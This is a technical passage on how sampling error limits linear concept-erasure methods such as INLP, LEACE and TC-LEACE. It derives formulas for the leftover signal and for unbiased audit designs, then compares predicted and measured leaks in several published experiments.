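A single estimate from m times as many labels would leave the same amount. Take a concept with exactly one direction and D² = 7.0, in 1,024 dimensions with 8,000 balanced labels per round. The AUROC available to a probe with unlimited data is 0.69 after one round, 0.64 after two and 0.56 after ten. It takes about 16 rounds to bring it down to 0.55, so a researcher who stopped there and counted rounds would report 16 dimensions instead of one. (These figures follow from the formula and are not measurements.)

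If the eraser reused one sample throughout, it would stop after the first round, because the class averages in that sample would already be equal. It runs more rounds only because the earlier estimates contain error that keeps showing up in new data.

Jin and colleagues ran a calibration in which the correct number of erasure rounds is known to be one. Their concept is an angle, encoded by its sine and cosine in two coordinates, and two further coordinates contain independent noise. In each round, a new linear probe learns to predict the sine and cosine, and the eraser removes both of the probe's weight directions at once. The procedure accepts a round only if the probe explains at least 10% of the variance in held-out data and its average angular error is at most 80 degrees. With 500 examples, 9 of the 20 runs accepted a second round, but none did with 1,000 or 4,000 examples.

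Incomplete training probably explains part of this result, which Jin and colleagues take as a warning about finite-sample error. The sine and cosine are coordinates of the representation, so a least-squares fit would recover both directions exactly from 500 examples. Their probe instead makes 100 passes through the training data in batches of 128, which is about 400 steps with 400 training examples. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight can move by roughly 0.4 in 400 steps, but some weights have to reach 1. The small sample therefore also left the probe poorly trained. Whatever the cause, the inaccurate first removal looked like a second set of concept directions.

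In another version they added the noise coordinates to the concept coordinates. This shear adds no concept directions, but it turns the probe's weights away from those that an eraser should remove. The share of runs that accepted a second round then changed with sample size in the opposite way:

| Examples | Original coordinates | Mixed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 75% |
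| 4,000 | 0% | 100% |

More data eliminated the extra rounds caused by estimation error but made those caused by the coordinates occur more consistently. With 4,000 examples, the mixed version accepted an average of 5.75 rounds, out of a maximum of eight. Each round removes two directions and the representation has only four, so the number of rounds was no longer related to dimension.

This distinction also settles an older puzzle about INLP. The blog post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes an attempt to remove gender from GPT-2's activations. Projecting out a linear classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a new classifier only from 95% to 90%. Projecting out a single direction from RLACE, which trains the projection and the classifier against each other, lowered accuracy to about 50%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees.

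Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the papers that introduced both methods, pointed out in a reply to the post that INLP has to remove many dimensions even on its training set, so poor generalization to held-out data can't be the main reason it needs so many. For classification, the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one whose removal hides it. Sampling error in the mean difference explains a separate problem, the signal that mean projection leaves in new data.

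Small samples can also add some rounds of INLP on the training set. Coordinates that are uncorrelated in the population still have chance correlations in a sample, and these turn the classifier's weights away from the sample mean difference. For a least-squares classifier and Gaussian data with equal variances, projecting out the weight direction leaves about d/n of the squared sample mean difference. With ten examples per dimension, this remainder is 10%, which is enough to add a few rounds but hardly enough to explain the dozens that INLP often uses.

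Jin and colleagues' results on photographs of hands fit Ravfogel's explanation. Ten rounds of removing raw classifier weights lowered the median AUROC to 0.598, which was still slightly higher than after a single covariance-corrected round.

Extra rounds do more damage when labels are scarce. Shao and colleagues removed the writer's dialect group from representations of tweets and then trained a classifier to predict sentiment. On data balanced between the groups, sentiment accuracy was 76% after INLP with the full set of dialect labels and 57% with 5,000 of them. After SAL with two directions, it was 76% in both cases. INLP with 5,000 labels also produced the smallest difference between the two groups, but any sentiment classifier close to guessing would show little difference between them.

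The stopping rule is another source of error. An eraser that stops when a probe fails will stop too early if the probe has too little training data to find the remaining signal. Requiring positive evidence that the probe performs at chance can make the eraser stop too late. For their image features, Jin and colleagues considered a rule that stops once the confidence interval for the AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55 for three rounds in a row. One of their held-out sets had 200 images, half of them positive. At chance, the standard error of an AUROC from such a set is √(201/(12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.041, so a 95% interval is about 0.16 wide, while the permitted range is only 0.10 wide. The rule would almost never stop the eraser, even if the first round had removed the concept completely.

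## Measuring the leftover signal on held-out data

The formulas so far predict how much signal an eraser should leave. Measuring how much a particular eraser leaves requires new data, and two common measurements fail for purely algebraic reasons.

### A probe trained on the fitting data

As explained earlier, a probe trained on the erased fitting data ends up with zero weights and a constant score. For logistic regression, this is because the gradient of the loss at zero weights, with the intercept set to predict the share of positives p, is proportional to

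Σ (zᵢ − p) x̃ᵢ

where x̃ᵢ is the i-th erased representation. This sum is n times the sample cross-covariance, which the eraser has just set to zero. A squared penalty on the weights doesn't change the result. Every comparison between two examples is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Jin and colleagues trained a probe on the fitting data and got .500 on separate test data, a result they call an "algebraic sanity check". Even an eraser fitted on random labels would pass this check.

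AUROC is a good check on the code. A value other than 0.5 can occur because the software dropped part of the mean difference or because the optimiser stopped early. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so leftover weights of 0.000001 can give the same value as weights of 1. It therefore helps to check the size of the weights before looking for a bug.

### Why a probe can score below chance

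A more careful researcher keeps the probe's training and test data separate but first fits the eraser on both. This is worse, because the probe then tends to predict the opposite of the correct label.

Let part A, with a share f of each class, train the probe, and let part B test it. Write a and b for the differences between the class averages in the two parts after erasure. Over all the data the erased class averages are equal, so

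f a + (1 − f) b = 0, and therefore b = −a × f/(1 − f)

The two differences point in opposite directions, so any linear probe that gives positives a higher average score than negatives in A gives them a lower one in B. This holds for every dataset, whatever its distribution.

The size of the reversal follows from the sampling noise. In whitened coordinates the two parts give the estimates δ + ξ_A and δ + ξ_B, and the eraser deletes their weighted average. What remains in A is

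a = (1 − f) P̂(ξ_A − ξ_B)

The true mean difference δ has dropped out, so the probe learns nothing but noise. Working out the expected length of b gives τ√(f/(1 − f)), where τ² is the sampling noise of the whole dataset. For a probe that uses the mean difference as its weights, and Gaussian classes,

AUROC ≈ Φ(−τ√(f/(1 − f))/√2)

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 balanced examples, τ is 1.75. Splitting the data into halves gives an AUROC of about 0.11, and five-fold cross-validation (f = 0.8) gives less than 0.01. Even with 100,000 examples, five-fold cross-validation gives an AUROC of 0.40.

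Partial overlap with the fitting data is harder to spot. The sign of the product a·b determines whether the probe scores above or below chance. Suppose the probe's rows belong to the fitting data and the test rows are new. Given the fitting data's overall mean difference, a random subset of those data has the same mean difference on average, and the eraser removes it. The expected value of a is then zero, and the probe scores at chance however much signal the eraser leaves. The same argument applies if the test rows belong to the fitting data and the probe's rows are new.

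| Rows the eraser has seen | Expected a·b | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the probe's nor the test rows | D′² | Above chance |
| Only the probe's rows, or only the test rows | 0 | Chance |
| Both | −τ² | Below chance |

These values are derived here, in whitened coordinates, and do not come from a published theorem. Only the first row of the table measures the leak on new data.

### Confound regression in brain imaging

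Neuroscientists encountered this artefact when using confound regression, which predicts each feature of a brain scan from a nuisance variable and subtracts the prediction. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from 217 structural scans while controlling for brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. They regressed brain size out of every feature using all the scans before cross-validating. The classifier scored significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones.

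In simulations on pure noise, accuracy fell further as the number of features grew and as the nuisance variable correlated more strongly with the label. Accuracy reached 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. A perfectly correlated nuisance variable is the label itself, so the regression subtracts each class's average, which is equivalent to fitting the eraser on all the data. The formula above predicts a similar result. With 1,000 features, 100 balanced examples and ten folds, the test classes would lie about 3 × √40 ≈ 19 standard deviations apart, in the wrong order.

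Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias may explain an earlier result, in which controlling for reaction time this way had eliminated an effect. To avoid the bias, they fit the regression inside each fold, on the training data alone. This gave chance accuracy on noise and above-chance accuracy on the real scans. A later paper, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, describes the same procedure as best practice.

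The remedy isn't enough for an eraser. Confound regression removes one variable so that a classifier can predict another, whereas an audit of an eraser trains a probe to predict the same concept the eraser removed. If the eraser and the probe are fit on the same training fold, the probe is constant by construction, so the audit needs three separate sets for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe.

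### Three sets, split by source

The design has four steps.

1. Assign each independent source of data, such as a person, patient or video, to one of three sets. All rows from one source stay together.
2. Fit the whole eraser on the first set, including any standardisation, the covariance and the number of directions to remove. Then freeze it.
3. Apply the frozen map to the second set and train the probe there. Any tuning uses a part of this set that shares no source with the rest.
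4. Apply the map to the third set and score the probe once. If the AUROC comes out below 0.5, report it as it is.

Jin and colleagues fix the orientation of the score in advance and never flip it. Flipping it to turn 0.46 into 0.54 would make noise look like signal.

Rotating the roles lets every source serve as test data, but the audited eraser is still fitted on only part of the data, about 58% in the design that He and colleagues used. Refitting it later on all the data would leave less signal. For a strong concept, the squared leftover separation falls in proportion to 1/n, so it would drop to roughly 58% of the audited value.

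Splitting by source is necessary because rows from one source share some of their noise. Take groups of k rows with the same label, and let ρ be the correlation between two rows of a group within their class, averaged over the whitened coordinates. The sum of k such rows has variance k + k(k − 1)ρ per coordinate instead of k. The effective number of independent rows is therefore

n_eff = n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

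Suppose 10,000 speech frames come from 100 recordings, with a balanced label such as the speaker's gender and ρ = 0.1. Then n_eff = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917, so the frames are equivalent to about 917 independent ones. Compared with 10,000 independent frames, τ² in 768 dimensions rises from 0.31 to 3.3, and the AUROC a probe can reach on new recordings for a strong concept rises from 0.65 to 0.90. Cutting the same recordings into more frames would not raise n_eff above 100/0.1 = 1,000.

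Splitting the data by frame would hide most of this, because frames from the same recordings would be in both the fitting and the audit data, and the eraser would remove their shared noise from both. Only the frame-specific noise, about 0.28, would show up in the audit. The audit result could be at most about 0.64 for an eraser that allows 0.90 on new recordings.

Sharing sources between the probe's training data and the test data has the opposite effect, because a probe that can identify a speaker can predict the speaker's gender from the training labels. In an abstract in BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues found that such groupings raise accuracy even when both classes come from the same distribution. The bias grows with the variance between groups.

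There are exceptions. If every source contains both classes equally often, as with video frames taken at and just before a touch, the shared noise cancels in the mean difference, and its variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ. When the concept is the speaker's identity, the probe and test sets have to contain the same speakers. Splitting by recording, as Naowarat and colleagues did, is then safer than splitting by frame.

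Discarding rows to balance a nuisance variable can also distort an audit's results. In the most extreme dataset that Snoek and colleagues simulated, discarding rows raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. A classifier got 75% of the discarded rows wrong, compared with 20% of the retained rows.

### The probe has sampling error too

With three clean sets, the probe measures real leftover signal, but usually only part of it. It has to estimate the leftover direction from its own m training examples, and that estimate is noisy for the same reason as the eraser's.

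Let δ′ be the true leftover mean difference, of length D′. A mean-difference probe uses the weights δ′ + ζ, where the noise ζ has expected squared length

τ_m² ≈ (d − 1)/(m p(1 − p))

The noise is nearly perpendicular to δ′, so the weights have length √(D′² + τ_m²), and their product with δ′ is about D′². Dividing one by the other gives the separation that the probe achieves:

D′²/√(D′² + τ_m²)

For the simulated concept in 1,024 dimensions, an eraser fitted on 8,000 balanced labels leaves a separation of 0.69, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.69.

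| Probe examples m | Separation achieved | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An audit with 200 examples would make this eraser look almost perfect. When τ_m is much larger than D′, the achieved separation is about D′²/τ_m, so halving the true separation D′ cuts the achieved separation to a quarter. Small audits therefore understate the leftover signal by a larger factor for good erasers than for bad ones.

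For strong concepts, the leftover separation is about τ, so a probe with as many examples as the eraser and the same class balance achieves 71% of that separation, while a probe with a third as many examples achieves half.

The formula also works backwards. If a probe reaches an AUROC of A, set s = √2 Φ⁻¹(A) and solve for the leftover separation:

D′² = (s² + √(s⁴ + 4s²τ_m²))/2

Jin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.572 in this set-up with 2,000 probe examples. That gives s = 0.257 and, with τ_m² = 2.05, D′ ≈ 0.63. A perfect probe would then reach an AUROC of about 0.67, which is much closer to the predicted 0.69 than the measured 0.572 is. The correction is approximate because their probe was a penalised logistic regression. It is also unstable near chance, where a small error in A changes D′ a lot.

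### Comparing two halves of the fitting data

One can also measure the tilt without training a probe. Divide the fitting data into two independent halves, again by source, and compute a mean difference from each. In whitened coordinates these are δ + ξ₁ and δ + ξ₂. The two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ, so only δ contributes to the product of the two estimates. Their cosine is therefore

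c ≈ D²/(D² + τ_h²)

where τ_h² is the sampling noise of one half. This is the earlier formula for cos²θ. The plain cosine between the halves thus estimates the *squared* cosine between one half's direction and the true one.

The full sample has half the noise of each half, so its own squared cosine is

cos²θ ≈ 2c/(1 + c)

Psychologists use the same expression, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict the reliability of a test of twice the length.

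In the 1,024-dimensional example, each half has 4,000 labels and τ_h² = 1.02. The cosine between the two halves' estimated directions should be 7.01/8.03 = 0.873, which corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees. Each estimate is only 21 degrees from the true direction, because both contribute noise to the angle between them. For the full 8,000 labels, cos²θ is 1.746/1.873 = 0.932, so the tilt is 15 degrees and the eraser removes 93% of the squared mean difference. The cosine should vary by less than 0.01 from sample to sample, so the estimate is good.

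This method fails for weak concepts. With D = 0.5, 768 dimensions and 1,000 labels, the expected cosine is 0.25/6.39 = 0.04. The cosine between two random directions is typically about that far from zero, so the estimate can easily be negative.

The choice of coordinates also matters. In the earlier example of a concept along one very wide direction, with 10,000 labels, the cosine between the halves would be 0.9999 in the original coordinates but 0.62 in whitened coordinates. The whitened value corresponds to the correct tilt of 29 degrees for the full sample.

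Agreement between halves also doesn't reveal errors that both share. If annotators mislabel the same kind of example throughout, the directions estimated from both halves will be wrong in the same way. Agreement is similarly inflated when the same people or concept examples appear in both halves.

### An unbiased estimate of the leftover separation

The leftover separation can be estimated directly on audit data, but the squared length of the mean difference after erasure overstates it. The expected value of that squared length is D′² + τ_m², and the noise term τ_m² is often the larger of the two. With 2,000 balanced audit examples in the running example, the expected value is 0.48 + 2.05 = 2.53, about five times too high.

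Two independent audit sets solve the problem. Whiten the mean difference from each, remove the component along the eraser's whitened direction, and call the results g₁ and g₂. Both equal the true leftover difference plus noise, and the two noises are independent of each other and of the eraser. Every term with noise in it averages to zero, so

E[g₁·g₂] = D′²

This holds for any sample size and for classes of any shape, provided the covariance used for whitening is correct.

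Splitting the 2,000 audit examples into two sets of 1,000 gives an expected product of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Products within one standard deviation of 0.48 correspond to an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.71 for a perfect probe. A probe trained on all 2,000 examples would have an AUROC of about 0.58, and testing it would require more data. Averaging the product over many random splits of the same data into halves lowers the standard deviation to about 0.11.

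When there is no leak, the standard deviation for two sets of m examples each is

√(d − 1)/(m p(1 − p))

Leaks whose D′² is smaller than about twice this value can't be distinguished from noise. With two sets of 1,000 examples, the limit is D′² = 0.26, or a perfect-probe AUROC of 0.64. Detecting a leak with an AUROC of 0.55 in 1,024 dimensions takes about 8,100 balanced examples per set, or 16,200 in total. Reducing the leak to that level takes about 130,000 fitting labels. Measuring the leak takes fewer labels because the measurement noise grows with √d, while the leak grows with d.

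Individual estimates can be negative. The average over folds should include these negative values, because setting them to zero or taking square roots before averaging brings the bias back.

The covariance is the weak point of this estimate. It should be computed from data outside both audit sets, such as the fitting set. Inverting a covariance matrix estimated from ν examples in d dimensions inflates the product by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/ν), or 1.15 for 8,000 examples and 1,024 dimensions. Dividing by this factor corrects the estimate for Gaussian data, but when ν is close to d, the factor becomes very large and the estimate is useless.

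Neuroscientists call this kind of product a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. Snoek and colleagues warn that it could become negatively biased if researchers first remove other sources of variance from the full dataset. If an eraser is fitted on both audit sets, the algebra above shows that the expected product is −τ² instead of D′².

### When is an AUROC above chance?

Chance accuracy is 0.5 only on average. Discover's *Machine Learning* describes simulations by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers trained on pure noise regularly exceeded 50% accuracy when samples were small. Accuracy estimates are just as uncertain when there is a real effect. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) estimates a 5% chance that a cross-validated accuracy is ten points above the true accuracy, and a 5% chance that it is ten points below.

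A permutation margin measures this spread for a given audit. The auditor keeps the eraser fixed, shuffles the concept labels in the probe's training data, retrains the probe, and scores it on the untouched test set. Repeating this many times gives the range of AUROCs expected when the probe has nothing to learn. The margin is the distance from 0.5 to the 97.5th percentile of these AUROCs, and a real result has to exceed 0.5 by more than this margin.

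He and colleagues set their margins this way, with a minimum of 0.02, and obtained 0.023 for face photographs and 0.079 for chest X-rays. The X-ray margin comes from 20 permutations, so the 97.5th percentile depends almost entirely on the largest one or two values. A few hundred permutations would give a steadier margin.

If all rows from one person share a label, the shuffle should reassign labels between people, not between single rows. A probe trained on labels shuffled by row mostly learns differences between rows, while the real probe also learns differences between people. The test AUROC fluctuates more along the directions that separate people, so shuffling by row gives too small a margin.

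A probe's AUROC can stay inside the margin even when the eraser has left some signal behind. With 2,000 independent balanced test examples, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.013, so the margin should be about 0.025. In 1,024 dimensions, a probe trained on 2,000 examples has an expected AUROC of 0.525 when D′ is 0.36. That is roughly at the edge of the margin, so this audit would miss the signal about half the time, even though a perfect probe would reach 0.60 on the same representations.

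## What held-out experiments have found

The result of a probe on new data reflects sampling error in both the eraser and the probe. Some studies describe their data in enough detail to calculate both errors and compare the calculation with the measured leak. The calculated values below come from the earlier formulas unless the text attributes them to a study.

### A simulated concept with one known direction

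The 1,024-dimensional simulation by Jin and colleagues is the cleanest test, because the correct direction is known. They drew 14,000 vectors and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate. They fitted mean projection on balanced samples from a pool of 10,000, trained a logistic regression probe on another 2,000, and scored the probe on the last 2,000. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds. As a control, they set the first coordinate to zero, which erases the concept exactly, and the probe's AUROC was 0.499.

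With estimated directions the probe did far better than chance:

| Labels n | Measured AUROC | Calculated, mean-difference probe | Calculated, penalised regression probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The third column assumes that the probe uses the raw difference between the class averages as its weights. Such a probe does not whiten, so the calculation has to use the original coordinates. There the true mean difference has squared length 8/π = 2.546, and the eraser's noise has squared length τ² = 4,092/n. The Euclidean tilt θ and the squared length r² of the remaining mean difference are therefore

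sin²θ = τ²/(2.546 + τ²) and r² = 2.546 sin²θ

The concept coordinate has a within-class variance of only 0.363, while every other coordinate has a variance of 1. The remainder lies partly along the concept coordinate, so the within-class variance along it is v = 1 − (2/π) sin²θ. The probe adds noise of squared length τ_m² = 4,092/2,000 = 2.046, almost all of it in directions with unit variance. The separation it achieves is

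r²/√(r²v + τ_m²)

For n = 1,000, sin²θ is 0.616, r² is 1.57 and v is 0.608. The separation is 1.57/√(0.95 + 2.05) = 0.906, which gives an AUROC of Φ(0.906/√2) = 0.74.

With 2,000 or more labels, this prediction agrees with the measurements to within 0.005, but with 100 labels it is 0.045 too low. Chance can't explain that gap, because the average of ten runs with 2,000 test examples each has a standard error below 0.005. The half-Gaussian shape of the classes doesn't explain it either, since the exact formula for this simulation also gives 0.84.

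Logistic regression is a better probe than the mean difference when the signal is strong. Part of the noise in a mean difference comes from chance correlations between the concept and the other coordinates in the probe's sample. Logistic regression can correct for these correlations to the extent that it can still predict the concept. After erasure with 100 labels, a linear score can explain 60% of the variance of the labels, so only the other 40% acts as noise. After erasure with 8,000 labels, it can explain 11%, and logistic regression loses its advantage.

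This can be calculated too. Jin and colleagues set the regularisation parameter C to 0.01. With the usual definition of C and small weights, logistic regression on m examples then behaves like ridge regression with a penalty of 4/(Cm) = 0.2. Let β² = (2/π) sin²θ be the explainable share of the label variance. Ridge regression shrinks the sample's principal directions by different amounts, and averaging over the eigenvalues expected for 2,000 examples in 1,023 dimensions gives the cosine between the probe's weights and the best ones:

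cos φ = 0.754β/√(0.594β² + 0.410(1 − β²))

The correlation between the probe's score and the concept coordinate is ρ = cos φ sin θ, and the predicted AUROC is 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2), as before. This prediction is within 0.01 of the measured value at every sample size. The predicted AUROC is 0.90 without erasure and 0.875 at n = 100, so an eraser fitted on 100 labels barely lowered it.

### Touch in photographs and video

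Real representations have correlated coordinates and an unknown true concept direction. Jin and colleagues repeated the test with V-JEPA2 features and the hand-touch concept, again in 1,024 dimensions, using LEACE with a shrunken covariance. They split the training data in five different ways into the usual three sets, each time by source video.

On the 100DOH photographs, AUROC fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On the TouchMoment video frames, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. At the largest fitting-set sizes, the standard deviation across the five partitions was below 0.014.

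Before erasure, probes had reached 0.885 and 0.944, which correspond to squared separations of 2.9 and 5.1. For 100 labels, the formula predicts 0.88 and 0.93 after erasure. The agreement between these predictions and the measured results is only weak evidence for the formula, because the eraser removes just 7% and 11% of the squared mean difference, and almost any theory would predict similar scores.

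The larger samples are a harder test. With 6,000 photographs, τ² is 0.68, the leftover separation is 0.74, and a perfect probe would reach 0.70. The result also depends on the probe's sample size. In a related experiment with 1,600 photographs, Jin and colleagues gave the probe about 30% of the data. The same share of the full set would be about 5,200 photographs, and a mean-difference probe trained on that many would reach 0.63. The measured value, 0.647, lies between this and the perfect probe's 0.70.

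For TouchMoment, the measured value of 0.626 is below the corresponding range of 0.66 to 0.74. One possible reason is that each positive clip has a negative counterpart that ends half a second earlier in the same video, so their shared noise cancels and the direction is more accurate than the number of clips suggests. The formula also counts all 1,024 dimensions equally, whereas a penalised probe makes little use of directions in which the features barely vary.

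LEACE's results were about as low on the photographs, and much lower on the video frames, as those of the covariance-corrected eraser that Jin and colleagues tested on the same features. LEACE used roughly a third as many examples on both. The two experiments used different test data and probes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier result that covariance noise tilts only the covariance-corrected eraser's direction.

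### Attributes of face photographs

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling" or "big nose". In each of 85 pairs of attributes, one was the concept to erase and the other was the task for which someone would share the representations. The representations had 768 dimensions and came from the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

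On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, every encoder and every cross-validation fold. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same erased representations, so most of the information that survives erasure here is nonlinear and does not come from sampling error.

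The linear leak is small, but it is larger than the formula predicts once the probe's own error is included. The eraser was fitted on about 93,000 photographs and the probe on a quarter as many. With a strong concept and a probe of that size, the achieved separation is τ/√5, which gives a predicted AUROC of 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.54 for one with 10% positives. The earlier comparison assumed a perfect probe and predicted 0.55 and 0.58. It seemed to agree better with the measured leak only because it left out the probe's error, which lowers the prediction.

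Repeated photographs of the same people could explain the difference. The dataset has about 20 photographs per person, so the 93,000 photographs show about 4,700 people. For an attribute with 20% positives, the formula gives 0.53 if all photographs are independent. Raising that to 0.546, the middle of the measured range, requires 2.6 times as much noise variance in both the eraser and the probe. If each person's label is the same in every photograph, an average within-class correlation of (2.6 − 1)/19 ≈ 0.08 between photographs of one person is enough. That correlation seems modest for photographs of the same face. However, labels such as "smiling" change between photographs, so they don't meet the same-label assumption.

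A probe can do better when it is also given the task label. For CLIP, logistic regression with the label averaged 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs in which task and concept were most strongly associated. There is no reason to expect sampling error to grow with that association, so much of the extra signal is information that LEACE is not designed to remove.

### Chest X-rays: two kinds of leftover signal

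The chest X-rays in the CANDID-PTX dataset make it possible to separate the two. The dataset contains 19,237 images from one hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung.

LEACE equalises the average representations of patients with and without a tube over the whole dataset. As He and colleagues show, the covariance between representation and tube is the sum of two parts, one from tube differences among patients with the same diagnosis and one from the association between tube and diagnosis. LEACE sets this sum to zero. If a linear classifier can still predict the diagnosis from the representation, the second part isn't zero, so the first can't be zero either. Some tube signal therefore remains within at least one diagnosis group, however much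 data is used to fit the eraser.

The alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the tube direction within each diagnosis group, for a total of up to two directions. It is not designed to remove information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis alone.

He and colleagues fitted both erasers on patients outside the test set in the main experiment, and on the data to be released in a follow-up. The data to be released included the test patients but not the patients used to train the probe. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression within each diagnosis group, first for patients without a collapsed lung and then for those with one. RAD-DINO is an encoder trained on chest X-rays, and BiomedCLIP is an encoder trained on biomedical images and text.

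| Eraser | Fitted on | RAD-DINO | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Other patients | 0.608 / 0.604 | 0.619 / 0.596 | 0.600 / 0.576 |
| LEACE | Released data | 0.564 / 0.530 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.560 / 0.526 |
| TC-LEACE | Other patients | 0.651 / 0.594 | 0.666 / 0.585 | 0.635 / 0.575 |
| TC-LEACE | Released data | 0.502 / 0.483 | 0.539 / 0.507 | 0.497 / 0.496 |

When an eraser is fitted on data that includes the test rows, its sampling error no longer helps a probe on average, for the algebraic reason given earlier. The signal left after LEACE in the second row is therefore mostly signal that LEACE never targeted. TC-LEACE does target that signal, and the probe's score falls to about chance in the last row. The highest score in that row, 0.539, is based on only 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung and has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

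The ranking changes on held-out patients. In the group without a collapsed lung, TC-LEACE leaves *more* linear signal than LEACE with all three encoders. TC-LEACE targets the right direction but estimates it from about 98 images with a tube, whereas LEACE estimates its single direction from about 820. With so few images, estimation error can outweigh the benefit of a better target.

The TC-LEACE leak is about as large as sampling error should produce. With RAD-DINO, the eraser's noise is 766 × (1/98 + 1/9,142) = 7.9 in the group without a collapsed lung and 766 × (1/722 + 1/1,119) = 1.75 in the other. The probe uses one set of weights for both groups, and its class-balanced training gives them almost equal influence. With about 25 tubes in one group and 180 in the other, the probe's noise has a squared length of about 10.2. Before erasure the probe reached 0.822, which implies a squared separation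 of about 5.1.

The prediction now depends on whether a tube shifts the representation in the same direction in both groups. If it does, the two estimates reinforce each other and

1/D′² = 1/5.1 + 1/7.9 + 1/1.75

so D′² is 1.1 and the probe should reach 1.1/√(1.1 + 10.2) = 0.33, or an AUROC of 0.59 in both groups. If the two directions are perpendicular, the same steps give 0.63 without a collapsed lung and 0.55 with one. The measured values are 0.651 and 0.594. This is a rough calculation that assumes equal covariances and a mean-difference probe, but it needs no second source of signal to get close.

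LEACE had less effect on neural networks, lowering their average AUROC within the diagnosis groups only from 0.771 to 0.740 when the eraser was fitted on data that included the test patients.

### Three million photographs without a clean test

Sampling error should disappear with enough examples, and one face-recognition study seems to confirm this. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of hiding gender and ethnicity in the 512-dimensional representations that face-recognition systems store. They fitted LEACE on 3.14 million labelled photographs from VGGFace2 and tested it on different people. A linear classifier's balanced accuracy for gender (the average of its accuracy on women and on men) fell from 65.1% to 48.0% after erasure, with chance at 50%.

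But they trained the classifier on the same photographs they had used to fit LEACE, which guarantees chance performance. Accuracy would have been close to 48.0% even if they had fitted LEACE to only a few thousand photographs, so the result doesn't show whether three million are enough.

The formula gives an estimate of what a clean test might find. If all 3.14 million photographs were independent, τ² would be 0.0007 and a perfect linear probe could reach a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. But the photographs show only 8,631 people, about 364 pictures each, and a face-recognition network is designed to give pictures of the same person similar representations. In the test data, Öztürk and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between two stored representations was 0.74 higher for the same person than for different people. If the within-person correlation in the fitting data were that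 high, the 3.14 million photographs would be equivalent to about 12,000 independent ones, and a linear probe could reach 57%. The 0.74 comes from representations that combine several pictures, so 57% is probably too high.

For nonlinear readers the question hardly matters here. A neural network recovered gender with 95.8% balanced accuracy before LEACE and 96.0% after it.

### Predicted and measured leaks

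The table compares the calculated leak with the measured one. It leaves out LEACE on the chest X-rays, where sampling error is only part of the leak, and the HuBERT speaker experiment, where the speakers changed between fitting and testing. Values are AUROCs unless given as percentages. A range appears where something about the data or the probe is unknown.

| Study | Data and concept | Fitting examples | Calculated | Measured |
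|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Simulation | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.754 |
| Jin and colleagues | Simulation | 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.572 |
| Jin and colleagues | 100DOH, touch | 6,000 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.647 |
| Jin and colleagues | TouchMoment, touch | 4,000 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.626 |
| He and colleagues | CelebA, many attributes | 93,000 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.538–0.554 |
| He and colleagues | X-rays without collapsed lung, TC-LEACE | 98 with a tube | 0.59–0.63 | 0.651 |
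| He and colleagues | X-rays with collapsed lung, TC-LEACE | 722 with a tube | 0.55–0.59 | 0.594 |
| Öztürk and colleagues | VGGFace2, gender | 3.14 million | 50.5–57% | No clean test (48.0% with the probe trained on fitting data) |
| Naowarat and colleagues | BERT, gender | About 250,000 | At most 54% | 58.6% |
| Naowarat and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT, gender | About 250,000 | At most 54% | 68.5% |
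| Naowarat and colleagues | HuBERT, phones | About 900,000 frames | About 9% | 29.6% |

The formula is right or nearly right in the first seven rows but fails badly in the last three, where independent sampling error alone can't explain the leaks.

When predicting gender from BERT representations of biographies, always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. The signal left by an eraser fitted on about 250,000 biographies should add a fraction of a percentage point. An accuracy of 58.6% requires a leftover separation of about 0.41, which is what an eraser fitted on 18,000 independent biographies would leave.

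The two BERT rows also contradict the formula, whatever the sample size. Fine-tuning doesn't change the dimension, the number of examples or the class balance, and gender is a strong concept in both models, so under the formula the leak should be the same. Instead, the separation needed to explain the leak rises from 0.41 to 0.95, and its square increases more than fivefold.

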